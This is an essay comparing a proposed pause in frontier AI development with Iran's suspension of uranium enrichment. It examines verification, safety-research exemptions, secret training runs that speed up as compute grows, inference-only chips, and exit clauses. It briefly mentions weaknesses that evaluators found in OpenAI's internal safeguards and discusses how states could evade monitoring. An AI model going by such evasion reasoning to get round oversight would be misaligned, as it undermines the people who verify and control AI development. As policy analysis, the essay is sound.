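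An exemption for safety work could cause particular trouble in a pause treaty. Safety researchers may need to train a model in order to study it, so a developer could defend training as safety research, much as Iran defended its UF6 run at Isfahan as a test. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, but it exempts alignment, security and safety work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from techtrenches.dev, points out that the company itself decides which work is exempt. The E3 dealt with Iran's argument in Paris by listing "all tests or production" among the suspended activities. A limit on computation would have a similar effect, because it counts operations whatever their purpose.

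### Work that continues during a pause

While its centrifuges were idle, Iran finished the Isfahan plant, assembled rotors and stored uranium that needed one more processing step before it could be fed into centrifuges. Anthropic has also kept working on what its delay does not cover. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

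Research that continues during a pause in pretraining may recover most of the lost time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In its model, a six-week delay in pretraining while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. A sustained 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research would cause a longer delay, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

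The estimates are very uncertain because they depend on a model of developments that have not happened yet. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring a company's position relative to its rivals, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous systems will arrive, and a company can fall behind its rivals without delaying the technology much.

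Chips are the closest counterpart to Iran's rotors. If countries kept building data centres during a pause, a cheater could train a banned model faster each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for an agreement between a leading country and a follower. In the model, as computing power grows, a secret effort reaches the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less time to detect it and respond.

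A much simpler calculation than Gan's shows the effect. Suppose a country would need T months to train a banned model in secret when the pause begins, and its computing power doubles every d months. After t months of the pause, it would need:

T / 2^(t/d)

If a secret run takes twelve months at the start of the pause and that time halves every year, the run takes six months after one year and three months after two. If the other side needs three months to detect the run and respond, the agreement no longer deters cheating after two years. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9.

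Iran kept making UF6 at Isfahan until the Paris halt took effect. A developer could similarly rush to pretrain a model before an agreement and improve it afterwards. Scher and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying their limit on post-training to models made before the agreement.

### Who checks

The IAEA could verify the halt at Natanz with seals, but it found the centrifuge workshops much harder to check. Checks on the AI companies' pauses have been weaker still. The techtrenches.dev commentary objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins.

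The same writer nevertheless believes that Anthropic did delay something. The company disclosed in the October prospectus for its public share sale that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, also debated whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time for post-training. Another expected that an employee would expose a sham. Securities law and whistleblowers offer some protection against an outright lie, but they cannot replace inspection, and neither would help much against a government.

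OpenAI has given outsiders more to examine. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported new weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Iran's suspension gives a reason to wait for such checks. In April 2004 Iran announced that it had stopped making centrifuge parts, but inspectors then found that only three of nine workshops had stopped.

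Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give resident evaluators employee-like access. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect their intellectual property. A treaty would face the same difficulty with military secrets, as the IAEA did at Parchin. The White House accord commits each company to work with an independent auditor but sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In Iran, a single agency, the IAEA, applied one set of rules and reported to a Board that could act on its findings.

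The treaty drafts would create something closer to the IAEA. Under Scher's draft, staff of a monitoring body could examine the data that developers use in monitored training runs, subject to restrictions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to detect secret cheating by a well-resourced state. It suggests making violations many times harder, for example by making a banned run take more than 100 times as long. A run that takes three months in the open would then take more than 25 years. This is a more realistic standard than certainty, which the IAEA never achieved in Iran.

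### What each side gets, and when

Iran closed its plants in 2004 in return for talks about benefits, whereas in 2014 it received benefits in instalments on fixed dates. A mutual AI pause would naturally provide benefits in instalments, because each side would receive the other's restraint for as long as it held back itself. In Gan's model, countries can sustain cooperation when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

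If the United States and China agreed to pause, the country that is behind would give up its chance to catch up, so it might ask for something more in return. For China this could well be access to advanced American chips, but Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks coordination on safety. The United States would then be withholding what China might want most, as it did with Iran when it opposed any enrichment there.

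Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

This would put Washington in roughly the position Iran accepted in Paris, and American critics would probably attack it the way Larijani attacked that agreement. The condition for resuming also resembles that of the Paris suspension, which was to last "while negotiations proceed". Someone would have to decide when the talks had failed, and the side that wanted to resume would have a reason to decide early.

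### Ending a pause

OpenAI ended its two-week pause on its own timetable, and it made its later restarts after judging its own safeguards adequate. Anthropic's delay has a minimum length but no maximum, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. He has also promised that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgement too. Rouhani claimed the same freedom in 2003, when he said the length of the suspension depended on Iran alone.

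Companies have good reason to reserve this right while they act alone, but rivals could not rely on each other's private judgement. An agreement between them would need an end date, a test for lifting the limits, or both. The inference-chip proposal has an end date, about ten years away. Trump's complaint about the JCPOA would apply to it too, since the limits could expire while the danger remained.

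Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland wants to prevent dangerous systems until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. Governments could agree to either test while disagreeing about what would satisfy it, which is how the E3 and Iran came to agree on "objective guarantees". Partly for this reason, a limit on the computing power that developers use for AI research would be easier to administer. Lifland's group prefers such a limit over Amodei's test, but governments would still have to decide when to lift it.

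The 2013 freeze suggests a workable compromise. Its six-month terms let both sides continue without claiming to have settled the final question, and the two sides tightened the limits when they renewed it. If Gan is right that the time to respond shrinks, short terms would also help by forcing the parties to update the monitoring.

A negotiated pause in AI development needs rules for exit. Iran notified the IAEA on 1 August 2005 that it would restart the Isfahan plant that day, and inspectors secured only a week's delay. Under the NPT, a state must give three months' notice before it withdraws. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the objectives of AI treaties and exit from them, cites arms-control treaties from the naval limits of 1922 to the New START agreement of 2010, which had a fixed term and a withdrawal procedure. In an AI agreement, a notice period would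 be of little use if a country could train the banned model before the period ended.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a different trigger, with developers pausing together whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. That would make the start of a pause less arbitrary, and passing the tests would be an obvious way to end it. The parties would have to agree on the tests before any of them knew which model would fail.

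### Voluntary promises that become duties

In Paris the E3 accepted in writing that Iran's suspension was not a legal obligation. Nine months later they called the restart a breach, and within another year the Security Council had made suspension mandatory. Iran's argument that the suspension was voluntary was legally sound but gave it little political protection. Other governments may conclude that a voluntary pause can become the minimum others expect of them.

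The White House accord creates no new legal duty, but Amodei hopes to turn Anthropic's voluntary steps into law because he thinks only a law will secure wide compliance. Iran, by contrast, resisted making its voluntary suspension legally binding. The Security Council's demand applied to Iran alone, while an AI law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so a company that has already slowed down would benefit from it.

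This holds only if the law is passed and covers everyone. A company that doubted either condition would have the same reason as Iran not to volunteer, and Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pledge in February. A government might also hesitate to offer a temporary halt if its rivals would call any later restart a violation. It would probably ask for wording like the Paris Agreement's, and the other side would have to decide in advance how to respond to a lawful restart.

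### Several rivals instead of one state

Iran was the only party that had to stop anything, because the E3 were not competing with it to build centrifuges and lost nothing when it suspended enrichment. An AI pause, however, would have to bind companies and states that fear each other's progress. In July Axios described the American labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might want to slow down but none can risk doing so alone.

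A negotiated pause in AI development faces practical as well as strategic obstacles. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and Trump's resistance. They note that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down by itself, but that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to list on the stock market. OpenAI had said, however, that it would hold off on listing in 2026 while it worked on safety. Iran's leaders had domestic critics but no shareholders, and no competitor was a few months behind them.

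Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. As thezvi points out, this is an objection to stopping alone, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. A joint pause that inspectors could verify would remove this objection. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, would remain.

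The risk of losing a lead by pausing may also be smaller than it looks. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Still, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, and the Paris suspension lasted eight and a half months without producing a settlement.

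Iran also faced the threat of referral to the Security Council. The same threat would have little effect on the main AI powers, the United States and China, because each can veto any measure against itself. A treaty between them would therefore depend on what each could do if the other cheated, including resuming its own development.

Governments have much more power over AI companies than the IAEA had over Iran, so a national pause in AI development could rely on enforcement that the agency lacked. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune.

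### Uranium and software

Inspectors at Isfahan could measure the uranium in the plant and account for nearly all of it. An AI model's weights are a computer file that can be copied without changing the original, so a count at one data centre cannot show whether a copy is running elsewhere. Anthropic's delay is partly meant to make its weights harder to steal, and the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News.

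Nuclear knowledge could also spread unseen, since Iran had bought centrifuge drawings and components from black-market suppliers. Inspectors concentrated on uranium and machines because these were physical objects. Inspectors of an AI pause could do the same with chips, and may have an advantage over the IAEA because a few companies control most of the chip supply chain. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference chip would lack operations needed for training, and that makers could restrict it to approved models. Nothing comparable exists for centrifuges. If such chips worked as intended, a country could keep running its AI services without being able to train better models.

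The limits are less stable for AI. The effort needed to enrich a given amount of uranium to 90 per cent does not change from year to year, so the E3 never had to consider that an Iranian discovery might make their definition of enrichment obsolete. Better algorithms let AI developers get more from the same computation, so a training limit can become too loose without anyone breaking it. Scher and colleagues say only that their limits appear safe with the methods of mid-2025, and they expect the monitoring body to adjust them. They also restrict research, partly for this reason.

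Research is hard to inspect, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore monitor chips and, for now, a small group of experts. As AI takes over more of the research, inspectors would need to focus more on the chips, and progress would speed up. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The IAEA's monthly visits to Natanz were frequent enough for a plant that had yet to run a full cascade, but monthly visits to a large data centre could miss a lot.

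### No Article IV, and no safeguards

No treaty gives states a right to develop AI comparable to the one in Article IV of the NPT. The E3 and Iran spent much of their effort on wording that let Iran stop enriching uranium without giving up the right it claimed to do so, and Iran rejected the August 2005 offer largely because the E3 would not accept enrichment. AI negotiators would start without that obstacle. Amodei defends continued development by citing its benefits and the danger of falling behind, and negotiators may find it easier to compromise on those interests than on a right.

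Governments could still treat AI as a matter of sovereignty. Joyner's argument for enrichment, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, applies equally to training an AI model. A country that believed it was behind might object that a pause would keep it behind permanently, much as Iran complained of discrimination. Negotiators might then need a clause leaving open what each country may build later.

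The lack of an AI treaty is also a disadvantage. The IAEA's Board of Governors could press Iran for a suspension because Iran had breached binding safeguards, and the agency's inspectors already knew the main sites. No comparable treaty obliges governments to declare their AI chips or training runs, so a state that secretly trained a dangerous model would not be violating such an obligation. Negotiators of an AI pause would have to create a system of declarations, inspectors and a body to hear complaints, all of which already existed in law when Iran suspended enrichment. Iran could invite the IAEA to verify its halt three weeks after the Tehran statement. A government that announced an AI pause today could invite evaluators such as METR, but they would have only the access it chose to give them.
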